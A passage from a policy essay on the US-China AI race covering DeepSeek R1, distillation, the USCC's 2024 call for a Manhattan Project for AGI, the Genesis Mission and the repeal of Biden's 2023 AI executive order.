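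R1 quickly changed American politics, and David Sacks cited it to defend the repeal of Biden's AI order. R1 showed that a Chinese company could follow a major American advance within months and on weaker hardware. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) report in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that R1 and its predecessor, V3, relied on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with the first export controls.

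People who thought China was years behind were wrong. But DeepSeek's R1 did not show that export controls were useless, because the company used H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to give Chinese customers as much performance as the rules then allowed. R1 was not evidence of a government plan either. DeepSeek had copied the direction of American research very quickly, rather than getting there first.

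The gap between the best American and Chinese models also narrowed on a broader measure, from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites these figures from Stanford University's AI Index, which took them from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. On the site's scale, a 9 per cent lead meant that voters would prefer the American model roughly two times in three, and a 2 per cent lead meant they would prefer it only slightly more than half the time.

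The gap did narrow, but votes on everyday questions are a poor measure of how well models do the hardest work. Two models can write equally pleasant emails even if only one can complete a long research project. The comparison also ends in February 2025, weeks after R1's release, when Chinese models looked especially strong.

By March 2026, according to Caixin, Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 top-scoring models on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Late in the year, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were Chinese. They were still some months behind the best American models, much as Anthropic had estimated in May. Chinese companies had stayed close for almost two years without taking the lead.

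Chinese open models had also become common in the United States. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American researchers engaged with them at broadly similar rates, and that researchers at American companies also referred to them. Yet the models hardly appeared in American patents. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies avoid naming them for legal and political reasons, although some of the absence may be because patents take time.

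The Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users of Chinese open-weight models in a report (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026). Companies like these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. China is therefore a serious competitor in the adoption race, whatever its position on AGI.

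American officials say Chinese companies stay so close through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission noted in April 2026 that Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, faced accusations of doing this on a large scale. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026).

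The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict it when the aim is to build a competitor. Sources disagree about how much it has helped narrow the gap. Reuters quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told the agency that it was one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, November 2026).

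A company that learns mainly from a stronger model can catch up cheaply, but someone else has to build that model first. If the official is right, heavy reliance on distillation would make China less likely to reach AGI before the United States, but more likely to reach it soon afterwards. American companies that race ahead would also be helping their Chinese competitors advance.

### "The most dangerous fiction"

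Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the best-known case against the race argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Amadori and colleagues quote at length. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. The strong version of the claim, that China is trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world, comes almost entirely from people and organisations connected with the United States. Many of them would benefit from what they recommend, through investment or looser regulation. He believes there is a race to AGI, but mostly among American companies.

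According to Transformer, which cites The New Yorker, Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Nine years later, there is no public evidence of the project.

Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that AI could plausibly give the leading country a decisive strategic advantage one day. This makes his warning more serious, because a false story about a race could then start one. If Chinese leaders hear that the United States is seeking permanent dominance through AGI, they have a reason to seek AGI themselves, even if they had been content to put AI in factories.

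Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not appear to be racing, but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. They add that the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls.

Some evidence suggests that American race talk affects debate in China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. One remark is weak evidence of what Xi Jinping's government will do, but it describes the sort of effect Ó hÉigeartaigh predicts.

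Chinese developers have also reacted to American policy. Jin and colleagues studied forks, which are copies of software projects that developers make in order to change them. Around major US policy events, forks of Chinese-linked language-model projects rose by an average of 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American-linked projects. Other developments in AI at the time may explain some of the difference. If American policy did cause it, the policy pushed Chinese developers towards software they could run and change themselves, not towards a national AGI project.

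American officials and executives have talked about an AI race with China since at least 2017, but the prediction that such talk would push China to race for AGI has been slow to come true. By 2026, Beijing's planners had gone only as far as proposing to "explore" AGI. Still, "fiction" is too strong a word for the whole rivalry, because China wants to lead the world in AI, use it in its military and reduce its dependence on American technology. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument works well against the claim that the Chinese state is racing to build AGI, but less well against the claim that Chinese companies are.

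### Could China be racing anyway?

China could be pursuing AGI in secret, as the United States did with the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. This possibility deserves some weight, especially because outsiders know little about how China's top leaders think about AGI. But a project on that scale would be hard to hide, because officials would have to conceal very large data centres and stop the best researchers from publishing at least their most important work.

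Jin and colleagues note that leading Chinese companies publish the weights of powerful models and that Xi called for open-source development at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Rendall and colleagues also see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. China could still have a hidden programme, but the lack of evidence for one is not evidence that China is hiding it well.

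A better objection is that companies can race without orders. No American president told OpenAI to pursue AGI, and the American race is mainly between private companies. If Alibaba or DeepSeek reached AGI first, the Chinese government could take control of it even if it hadn't ordered its development. This is a good reason to watch the companies closely, but it doesn't justify describing their efforts as a state crash programme, because companies that lack chips can't simply call on the government's money and authority to get them.

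Intentions can also change quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose case for an American victory depends on China being a formidable rival, wrote in 2024 about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilised. His argument was a prediction, so evidence that China had not yet mobilised does not refute it. Trivium notes that planners included AI agents in the 2026 plan only months after agents became popular, and calls the speed of Chinese policy responses "sometimes startling". In the 2017 plan, the State Council praised the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings".

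Beijing could decide within a week to race for AGI, but getting the chips would take longer. The government would have to take them from companies already using them, buy more abroad despite export controls, or wait for domestic factories to improve. The United States would probably have some warning, though perhaps not much if AI was already speeding up its own development.

If China isn't racing, some Americans might conclude that the United States should race anyway because it would win easily. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern agrees that winning is easy when only one side races, but asks what happens next. If the United States reached AGI a year or two before China, it would have to decide whether to stop China from catching up, and how.

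### The missile gap

Americans have overestimated a rival's programme before. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, many politicians and journalists warned of a "missile gap". In 1958 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. After American satellites began photographing the launch sites, the National Intelligence Estimate of September 1961 put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, which meant the United States was ahead.

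The comparison with AGI is strongest in how the claim spread. In both cases, people assumed a rival was doing whatever it was capable of doing, and the claim helped those who wanted money or political office. Rendall and colleagues place the technology industry's lobbying in a longer history in which groups that had privileged information and stood to gain from competition exaggerated foreign threats.

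Soviet leaders encouraged Americans' mistaken belief in a missile gap by boasting about their missiles, whereas Chinese leaders rarely mention AGI. Americans in the 1950s feared they were falling behind, while most people who invoke the AI race say the United States is ahead and must stay ahead. The evidence that Chinese models are close to American ones is also much stronger than the evidence about the Soviet missile force was in 1960, because anyone can download the models and test them. Americans may, however, be exaggerating China's intention to build AGI.

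Both sides can draw a warning from the aftermath. Kennedy's administration continued a large missile build-up after learning that the gap didn't exist, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Historians disagree about how far the American build-up caused the Soviet one. Someone who said in 1961 that the Soviets were not racing would have been right about how many missiles they had, but would have badly misjudged their build-up over the next decade.

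Satellite images settled the argument about missiles because analysts could count the launchers. China's intentions can't be observed directly, but a crash programme to build AGI would probably leave traces, such as chips gathered under one authority or leading companies that suddenly stopped releasing their models. The USCC presented no evidence of such traces in November 2024, when it urged Congress to start an American programme to reach AGI first.

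## The Manhattan Project recommendation of 2024

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) sent Congress its annual report, *2024 Report to Congress*, which contained 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress should create and fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission asked Congress to authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also asked Congress to direct the secretary of defence to give a "DX" priority rating to items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem".

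The multiyear contracts matter because Congress usually funds agencies a year at a time, while a company deciding whether to build a large data centre wants a much longer commitment from a customer. The commission did not say which agency would run the programme, what it would cost, who would own the AGI or how anyone would keep it under control. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios that the commission had largely left the contracting arrangements to the executive branch.

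All 12 commissioners voted for the report. The vote covered the whole document, which also deals with Taiwan, the Middle East and unsafe consumer goods, so it doesn't show that all 12 were enthusiastic about racing to AGI. They did agree, however, that the proposal was among the ten most important recommendations.

The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second standard is higher than the first. A system that did accounting, chemistry and translation about as well as working professionals would meet the first, but it would have to beat the best accountant, chemist and translator alive to meet the second, which is close to what Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence. Congress would have to choose one standard before anyone could write a sensible contract.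 Otherwise, a company could claim to have finished when it met the lower standard, while the government still expected the higher one.

### What a DX rating does

A DX rating moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. It comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to put national defence work first. The Defense Contract Management Agency's *Defense Priorities & Allocations System (DPAS)* describes two ratings, DO and DX, and explains that the secretary of defence approves DX for programmes "of the highest national priority". According to an industry guide from NDIA, a defence trade association, the vast majority of Pentagon contracts carry a DO rating and very few programmes get DX.

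Suppose a factory that makes large electrical transformers has an unrated order from a city utility, a DO-rated order from a Navy shipyard and a DX-rated order from a data centre in the AGI programme. The ratings change the delivery schedule only if the factory can't fill all three orders on time, in which case the data centre's order comes first, the shipyard's second and the utility's last.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024), the factory would have ten working days to accept or reject the DX order in writing, and could refuse only for reasons the regulations allow. It would have to pass the rating on to its American suppliers for the parts it needed. The utility could not claim damages from the factory for the delay.

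The commission's request does not fit this system well. Officials authorise a rating for a particular programme, and buyers then put it on individual orders, but the commission wanted it for "items" across a whole industry. If officials approved DX ratings for everything AI companies buy, those companies' orders would go ahead of orders from utilities, hospitals and most of the Pentagon's own. The AI companies would get no priority over each other, because all DX orders rank equally.

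A DX rating also has no legal force outside the United States, where most of the critical chips come from. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's own technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced chips designed by Nvidia and AMD. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed 18 countries where American companies could seek official help with priority orders, including the Netherlands and South Korea but not Taiwan.

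Officials could still rate an order placed with Nvidia in California, but this would mostly change which customers got the chips, and TSMC would not increase production. The rating would do more for transformers, turbines and other equipment made in America, so it is better suited to speeding up data centre construction than to solving the chip shortage.

### The evidence for a race

The technology chapter makes a good case that China is a serious rival in AI. It describes more than $150 billion of state-led investment in Chinese chipmaking since 2014 and a target to raise the country's total computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025. It also cites a study of almost 2,000 Chinese military purchasing contracts from 2020, of which 119 directly concerned AI, most often for autonomous vehicles. The chapter cites Project 596, which gave China an atomic bomb in 1964, as a precedent for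 national technology drives.

But the same chapter shows the United States ahead in most of what AI requires, including advanced chips, computing power, cloud services and models. Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Alibaba's chairman said in April 2024 that Chinese AI developers were at least two years behind American ones. The commission also thought censorship might hold Chinese models back, since developers had to test them with tens of thousands of questions to check that their answers were politically safe.

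None of this shows that China was trying to build AGI. On the day the report was published, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that it mentions AGI only a handful of times in 793 pages, always where it recommends that the United States race to build it. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely asked why the commission had left out solid evidence for this claim, if there was any.

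Lovely also found basic technical mistakes. The commission refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". It also says that generative models "transmit algorithms into text", which is meaningless. These mistakes suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the chapter, which makes it harder to take the commission's judgement about AGI on trust. They don't refute the recommendation, since the commission could still be right about China.

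The commissioners had also received classified briefings and could put what they learned in a classified annex, so they may have seen evidence the public had not. But Kuiken defended the proposal by arguing that the country should not wait for evidence, and he did not hint that any secret evidence existed.

Kuiken told Axios in early 2025 that Americans should assume "at any time" that China's progress was about to surprise them, and not rely on intelligence agencies to warn them. At a hearing on the report, he said that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" (The Washington Times, 2024). Together, these claims make a respectable argument. If coming second is a permanent disaster and the warning may never come, even a modest chance that China is racing could justify a large programme.

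DeepSeek released R1 two months after the report, which made Kuiken's advice to expect surprises look wise, although R1 came from a company and not a government programme. By May 2025, Kuiken was saying in The Washington Times (2025) that he assumed China's best work was "behind the curtain" and that Americans should assume so "at all times". Much like believers in the missile gap, he was reasoning in a way that no evidence could disprove, because a strong Chinese model would confirm his assumption and a weak one would only mean that China was hiding something better.

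A country that expects to be surprised also has options besides racing, such as spending more on learning what Chinese laboratories are doing or on protecting its own. Kuiken's case for a race depends on the claim that second place would be permanent, and the commission barely argues for it. The technology chapter says in general terms that leading in key technologies will tip the balance of power, but it doesn't explain why a lead in AGI would last.

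Kuiken also said little about losing control of AGI. When Axios raised the danger, he replied that he would rather the American government have AGI than the Chinese government, and that the country would have to confront the risks along the way. Most Americans would probably share his preference, but they would not get what they wanted if neither government could control the system.

### How well the Manhattan and Apollo comparisons fit

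Kuiken defended the commission's analogy by saying that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme were "all contracts with industry". This is largely true. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, and contractors did most of the work on Apollo. But the government paid for both projects, directed them and owned the results.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | USCC proposal |
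|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | The government, about $2 billion by the end of 1945 | The government, about $25 billion | The government, on top of much larger private spending |
| Who owned the result | The government | The government | Not specified |
| Was the rival racing? | Germany dropped the idea of a full-scale bomb programme in 1942 | Yes, but the Soviet Union committed to a crewed landing only in 1964 | No public evidence of a Chinese state programme |
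| Secrecy | Strict, but Soviet spies got in | Largely public | Not specified |
| When the goal was reached | July 1945, about three years after the Army took over | July 1969, eight years after Kennedy announced it | No agreed test |

The Manhattan Project comparison is weakest on funding. In 1942 no company was going to build an atomic bomb without the government, whereas in 2024 several companies were already trying to build AGI. Kuiken later estimated that the programme would need $10 billion to $30 billion over several years. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the USCC, cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made at least $350 billion in AI-related capital investments in 2025. At that rate, the four companies would spend the programme's entire budget in ten days to a month.

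On that budget, the government would be a fairly small customer of an industry it was supposed to lead. The programme might still matter if it gave companies priority for scarce equipment, access to classified data or better protection from spies. Another commissioner, Randall Schriver, seemed to mean something like this when he said the private sector would be the "lead generator" of progress but the government still had a role. But companies that pay most of the cost will expect to own most of what they build, so the government might "acquire" little more than paid access to AGI.

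The history of the German bomb programme should also worry anyone planning a race. American scientists had good reason to fear the programme in 1942, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission less than four years earlier. In late 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos after concluding that Germany was out of the race. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States tested its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered. The project continued despite evidence that its rival wasn't racing, because by then it had other purposes and a great deal of momentum.

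The Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States after the war. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets detailed information about the plutonium bomb. They tested a close copy in August 1949, ending an American monopoly that had lasted four years. This counts against Kuiken's fear of a "perpetual" disadvantage, although he could reply that AGI might improve itself during those four years in a way that bombs could not.

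AI companies would be harder to seal off than Los Alamos was. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the consultancy Gladstone AI concluded from interviews with researchers, intelligence officers and others that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. If Gladstone is even partly right, China could obtain the results of a programme that spent more on AGI without first improving security.

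The Manhattan Project and Apollo also had clear end points. The first had to produce a bomb that exploded, and the second had to meet Kennedy's goal of putting a man on the moon and bringing him home safely. Apollo is in some ways the more reassuring comparison, since the Soviet Union could lose the race to the moon without losing its security, but the commission chose the Manhattan Project, which had produced a weapon.

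### Would a race to AGI invite an attack?

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence imply that racing would be self-defeating. People who want the United States to race usually believe that the winner will gain an overwhelming military advantage. If Chinese leaders believe this too, they will see an American project nearing success as a threat to their survival and have a strong reason to sabotage it, or even go to war, before it is finished.

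Katzke and Futerman also warn of two domestic dangers. A system powerful enough to defeat a superpower might also be too powerful for its builders to control. If they could control it, the few people in charge might no longer need the consent of courts, Congress or voters. They conclude that each side would be better off holding back if it could trust the other to do the same, so governments should work on ways to verify each other's behaviour.

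*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also opposed a government-backed Manhattan Project for AGI. It proposed deterrence, transparency and international cooperation instead (Fortune, 2025). Its form of deterrence, "mutual assured AI malfunction", is named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that saw a rival close to dominance could first spy on the project, then use cyberattacks to spoil its training runs, and as a last resort bomb its data centres or power plants. The threat of these attacks is meant to deter both sides from trying to break away.

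Schmidt and Wang were unlikely opponents of the idea. Schmidt had chaired the NSCAI, which told the government that it "must win", and Wang's company sold AI services to the Pentagon. Schmidt had also founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank whose memo to the incoming president two months earlier, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), had called for "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project.

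Supporters of a national project have several replies. Kuiken said that people who feared starting an arms race were too late, because "there basically is one going on right now". A stronger reply is that China might not dare to attack. Bombing a data centre in Texas would risk war with a nuclear power, while a cyberattack might delay a project by only a few weeks. China would also have to know when to act, and although satellites can find a large data centre, they can't show whether the researchers inside have just discovered a much better training method.

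These are good reasons to doubt that sabotage would reliably stop an American project, but they don't make the situation safe. Leaders who can't tell how close a rival is may wait too long, or panic and attack too early. Even an uncertain threat can be dangerous between two countries with nuclear weapons.

Supporters could also point out that private companies create much the same problem. If an American company were about to build a system that could dominate the world, Beijing would have reason to stop it whether or not Congress had funded the work. Gladstone's findings suggest that private laboratories would be easier targets, which is an argument for the government to help protect them. A national project would, however, add a declaration of intent. Chinese leaders might dismiss a chief executive's talk of superintelligence as a way to raise money, but they would find it harder to dismiss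 an act of Congress "dedicated to racing".

The objection is strongest against people who think AGI would bring permanent dominance, because they can't easily expect China to do nothing while the United States builds it. If AGI would bring only a large but temporary advantage, China would have less reason to attack, but the United States would also have less reason to race.

In a policy exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI gave a lasting first-mover advantage. The USCC recommended racing to AGI without asking for that assessment. Tegmark (2024) objected to the whole idea in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* the day after the USCC's report came out, calling it a "suicide race".

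### What became of the proposal

Congress did not create the programme. When Kuiken and Schriver spoke to Axios in early 2025, they were still presenting the report to lawmakers, who were mostly busy with the budget. In the annual defence bill passed that December, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a committee to plan for far more advanced AI, including AGI, but this fell far short of paying companies to build it. Some members wanted to limit the powers the commission had hoped to use. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a House bill that would extend the Defense Production Act for five years but add conditions on when the president could invoke its priority powers.

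The USCC's 2025 report did not include an AGI programme among its main recommendations. It instead proposed a national race in quantum computing, with a "Quantum First" goal for 2030. It also gave considerable attention to China's industrial base, where progress in one industry feeds progress in others.

By March 2026, a paper written for the commission had weakened the original case for a race to AGI. Luong, a senior policy analyst at the commission, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but describes China as trying to lead by using AI everywhere and improving it as it goes, rather than through "a single breakthrough model". A crash programme to build AGI would do little to counter that strategy.

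The Manhattan Project comparison predated the USCC's proposal and outlasted it. Trump's allies used it in July 2024, in a draft order calling for "Manhattan Projects" in military technology. On 24 November 2025, a year after the USCC's report, Trump signed the order creating the Genesis Mission and described the effort as comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. He put it under the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge that grew out of the original project.

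The USCC, however, wanted the government to acquire AGI, while Trump told the Energy Department to use AI to speed up science. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the result as a "scientific platform". The platform combines the laboratories' supercomputers with federal research data, so that scientists can train specialised models and build AI agents that help design and run experiments. Success would mean faster progress in fields such as fusion, materials and medicine, which would not require a system that beats the sharpest human minds at every task.

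By the time the Department of Energy published *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), the Trump administration was using "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so the title isn't evidence of a step towards the commission's goal.

The mission has funding but spreads it thinly across many projects, whereas a crash programme would put most of its money behind one goal. Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that by July 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission, with 278 projects under way. That is half of Kuiken's lowest estimate. Even if all of it went to those projects, they would get an average of about $18 million each. By October there were 297 projects, and Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reports $159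 million in new awards for a second phase.

Trump's order also gave the government none of the special powers the USCC had requested, including multiyear contracting authority and a DX rating. The work depends on funding from Congress, and some scientists have worried that this means taking money from other research. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) says that Darío Gil, who heads the mission, has denied reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission.

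## Repealing the 2023 executive order

The USCC wanted to use the Defense Production Act to give priority to orders placed by AI companies. Biden had already used the same law in Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to require developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report what they were building. Such models are large, general-purpose and could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons.

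### What developers had to report

The 2023 executive order required companies to report which models they were training or planning to train, who held the finished weights, and how they protected the models and weights from theft. Developers also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, and explain what they had done about any problems. Anyone who owned or acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

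The training threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that capacity would need about 100,000 of the leading chips of 2023 and, at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. The order did not require companies to get permission before training or releasing a model, and it gave officials no power to block a model whose test results worried them.

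On 26 January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as building such models or planning to. That September the bureau proposed a rule requiring regular reports (Federal Register, 2024), but the rule never became final.

Under the proposed rule, a company planning an August training run above the threshold would have had to email the bureau by 15 April. The bureau would have replied with questions about the run, the weights, security, and safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. Answers to follow-up questions would have been due within a week. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

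The bureau defended the rule partly on competitive grounds, before anyone cited competition with other countries as a reason to scrap the required reports. It argued that American defence companies would need these models to remain internationally competitive, and that officials had to know who was building them to decide whether to "stimulate development". It also wanted to prepare for what "foreign adversaries" might do with such models.

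### What the repeal ended and what survived

Trump revoked the order as one of 78 items in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It is listed between an order about COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one about sanctions in the West Bank.

The repeal's immediate effect was fairly small. *AI tug-of-war*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, counts 150 requirements that Biden had placed on more than 50 federal bodies, but agencies had already done most of the work. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), a briefing from the law firm Wiley Rein, says the Biden administration had reported that agencies met their goals apart from a few deadlines in 2025.

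Frontier developers were no longer under a presidential order to report to the government. Trump also froze unfinished regulations, which stopped the reporting rule. In *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the freeze also covered a January 2024 proposal that would have required American cloud companies to tell the government when foreigners rented their computers to train large AI models.

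The cloud proposal was arguably the part of Biden's order most useful against China, because officials could have used it to learn when a Chinese company was training a large model on rented American chips. In November 2026, the Trump administration addressed a related problem by requiring licences for Chinese companies to remotely access chips in overseas data centres.

Guidance on managing AI risks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, remained in place after the repeal. The guidance had always been voluntary, though many companies used it as a benchmark, according to Baker McKenzie. Biden's January 2025 orders on AI infrastructure and cybersecurity also remained in place at first. Trump revoked the infrastructure order in July 2025, according to the notes to federal law reproduced by Counsel Stack.

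Three days after the repeal, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He ordered an AI action plan and a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and he gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies use and buy AI.

Under Biden's policy, agencies had to either show that their AI tools weren't harming the public or stop using them, as Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order* explains. In April 2025, the budget office issued memos that replaced Biden's categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI with a single category, "high-impact" AI. Agencies still had to test those systems before using them, so the change was much milder than the language about removing barriers suggested.

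### The reasons given for the repeal

Republicans had promised the repeal at least six months earlier. The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) quotes the party's platform and describes an order that Trump's allies were drafting. Employees of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank led by former Trump officials, had worked on the draft, though the institute said the draft was not its official position. The draft still called for AI models to be evaluated, by new "industry-led" agencies.

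After the repeal, the administration gave its reasons in Executive Order 14179 and in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025). David Sacks added his own reasons a few days later.

| Date | Source of the reason | Reason given | Is China named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Republican platform | The order "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" | No |
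| July 2024 | Draft order by Trump's allies | "Unnecessary and burdensome regulations" | Not in the account by The Washington Post, which mentions "foreign adversaries" |
| 20 January 2025 | Order 14148, the repeal | "Radical practices within every agency"; nothing specific to AI | No |
| 23 January 2025 | Order 14179 | To "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" | No |
| 23 January 2025 | White House fact sheet | Requirements that "would stifle private sector innovation" | No |
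| 27 January 2025 | Sacks's post on X | Biden's order "hamstrung American AI companies" | Yes |

The official documents don't mention China, though officials may still have had it in mind. Global dominance implies a rival, and China was the only plausible one. In the weeks before the 2024 convention, Trump told the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, that the United States needed more energy for AI to compete with China. But that was an argument for expanding the energy supply, while the written case against Biden's order was about regulation and ideology.

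The complaints about ideology also had little to do with frontier models. In Executive Order 14179, Trump called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". This could be an objection to the sections of Biden's order on equity and civil rights, but it hardly applies to reporting training runs or testing models for biological weapons risks. If Trump had objected only to those sections, he could have repealed them and kept the reporting requirements.

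### Did DeepSeek vindicate the repeal?

Sacks wrote his post on the day that alarm about DeepSeek cut the value of American shares by more than $1 trillion. He said R1 showed that the race would be "very competitive" and that Trump was "right to rescind the Biden EO". He argued that Biden had restricted American companies "without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)"

R1 can't have caused the repeal, because DeepSeek released it the same day and Republicans had promised the repeal months before. Sacks claimed only that R1 proved Trump right. To do that, R1 would have to show that Biden's order had slowed American companies down. But OpenAI previewed o1, the model that R1 roughly matched, while the order was in force. R1 was good evidence that Chinese companies could catch up quickly, but not that the order had held American companies back.

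Sacks was also too confident about China. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, objected that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. Some of the Chinese rules concern political censorship, so they are a poor equivalent of the reports Biden required, but they were still a burden that American developers didn't have.

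The Commerce Department's own estimates make "hamstrung" hard to defend. In the Federal Register, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It noted that the training threshold was higher than the computing power used to train "all or virtually all models in use".

The bureau expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies, about as much as two and a half people working full time. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 330 hours a year. Even if they paid lawyers $1,000 an hour to do all of it, the total would be $5 million a year, divided among some of the richest companies in the world.

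The estimate may be too low, because agencies have an incentive to understate the burden of their own rules and this figure covers only the reporting. A company might also delay a training run while its lawyers discussed an answer, or worry that its secrets would leak from the government. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. But even if the true burden were ten times larger, it would equal only 25 full-time jobs across the industry.

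A better argument for the repeal is that Biden's order pointed towards heavier rules. The White House had told officials to take steps to "mandate" AI safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. It had also asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. The Commerce Department could change the reporting thresholds without congressional approval.

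An investor deciding in 2024 whether to fund a data centre for 2027 had reason to care about the reporting requirements, as did a start-up that was too small to report but hoped to grow. Some Republicans in Congress also thought Biden was misusing the Defense Production Act, according to ARI. They could fairly ask what a later president might demand if a law about defence production could be used to require safety reports on software.

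This is a reasonable case for repealing the order, but it concerns the effects that future rules might have had. Rules that never took effect could not have hampered companies much in 2024, and R1's success is not evidence of what those rules would have done. The government could also have dropped its plans for heavier rules and kept requiring the reports, which gave it information about dangerous models at little cost.

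Trump's description of the 2023 order became harsher over time. In December 2025, he called it "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry" in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), his order against state AI laws. The 2023 order had not paralyzed the industry, which spent 2024 building larger models and data centres.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

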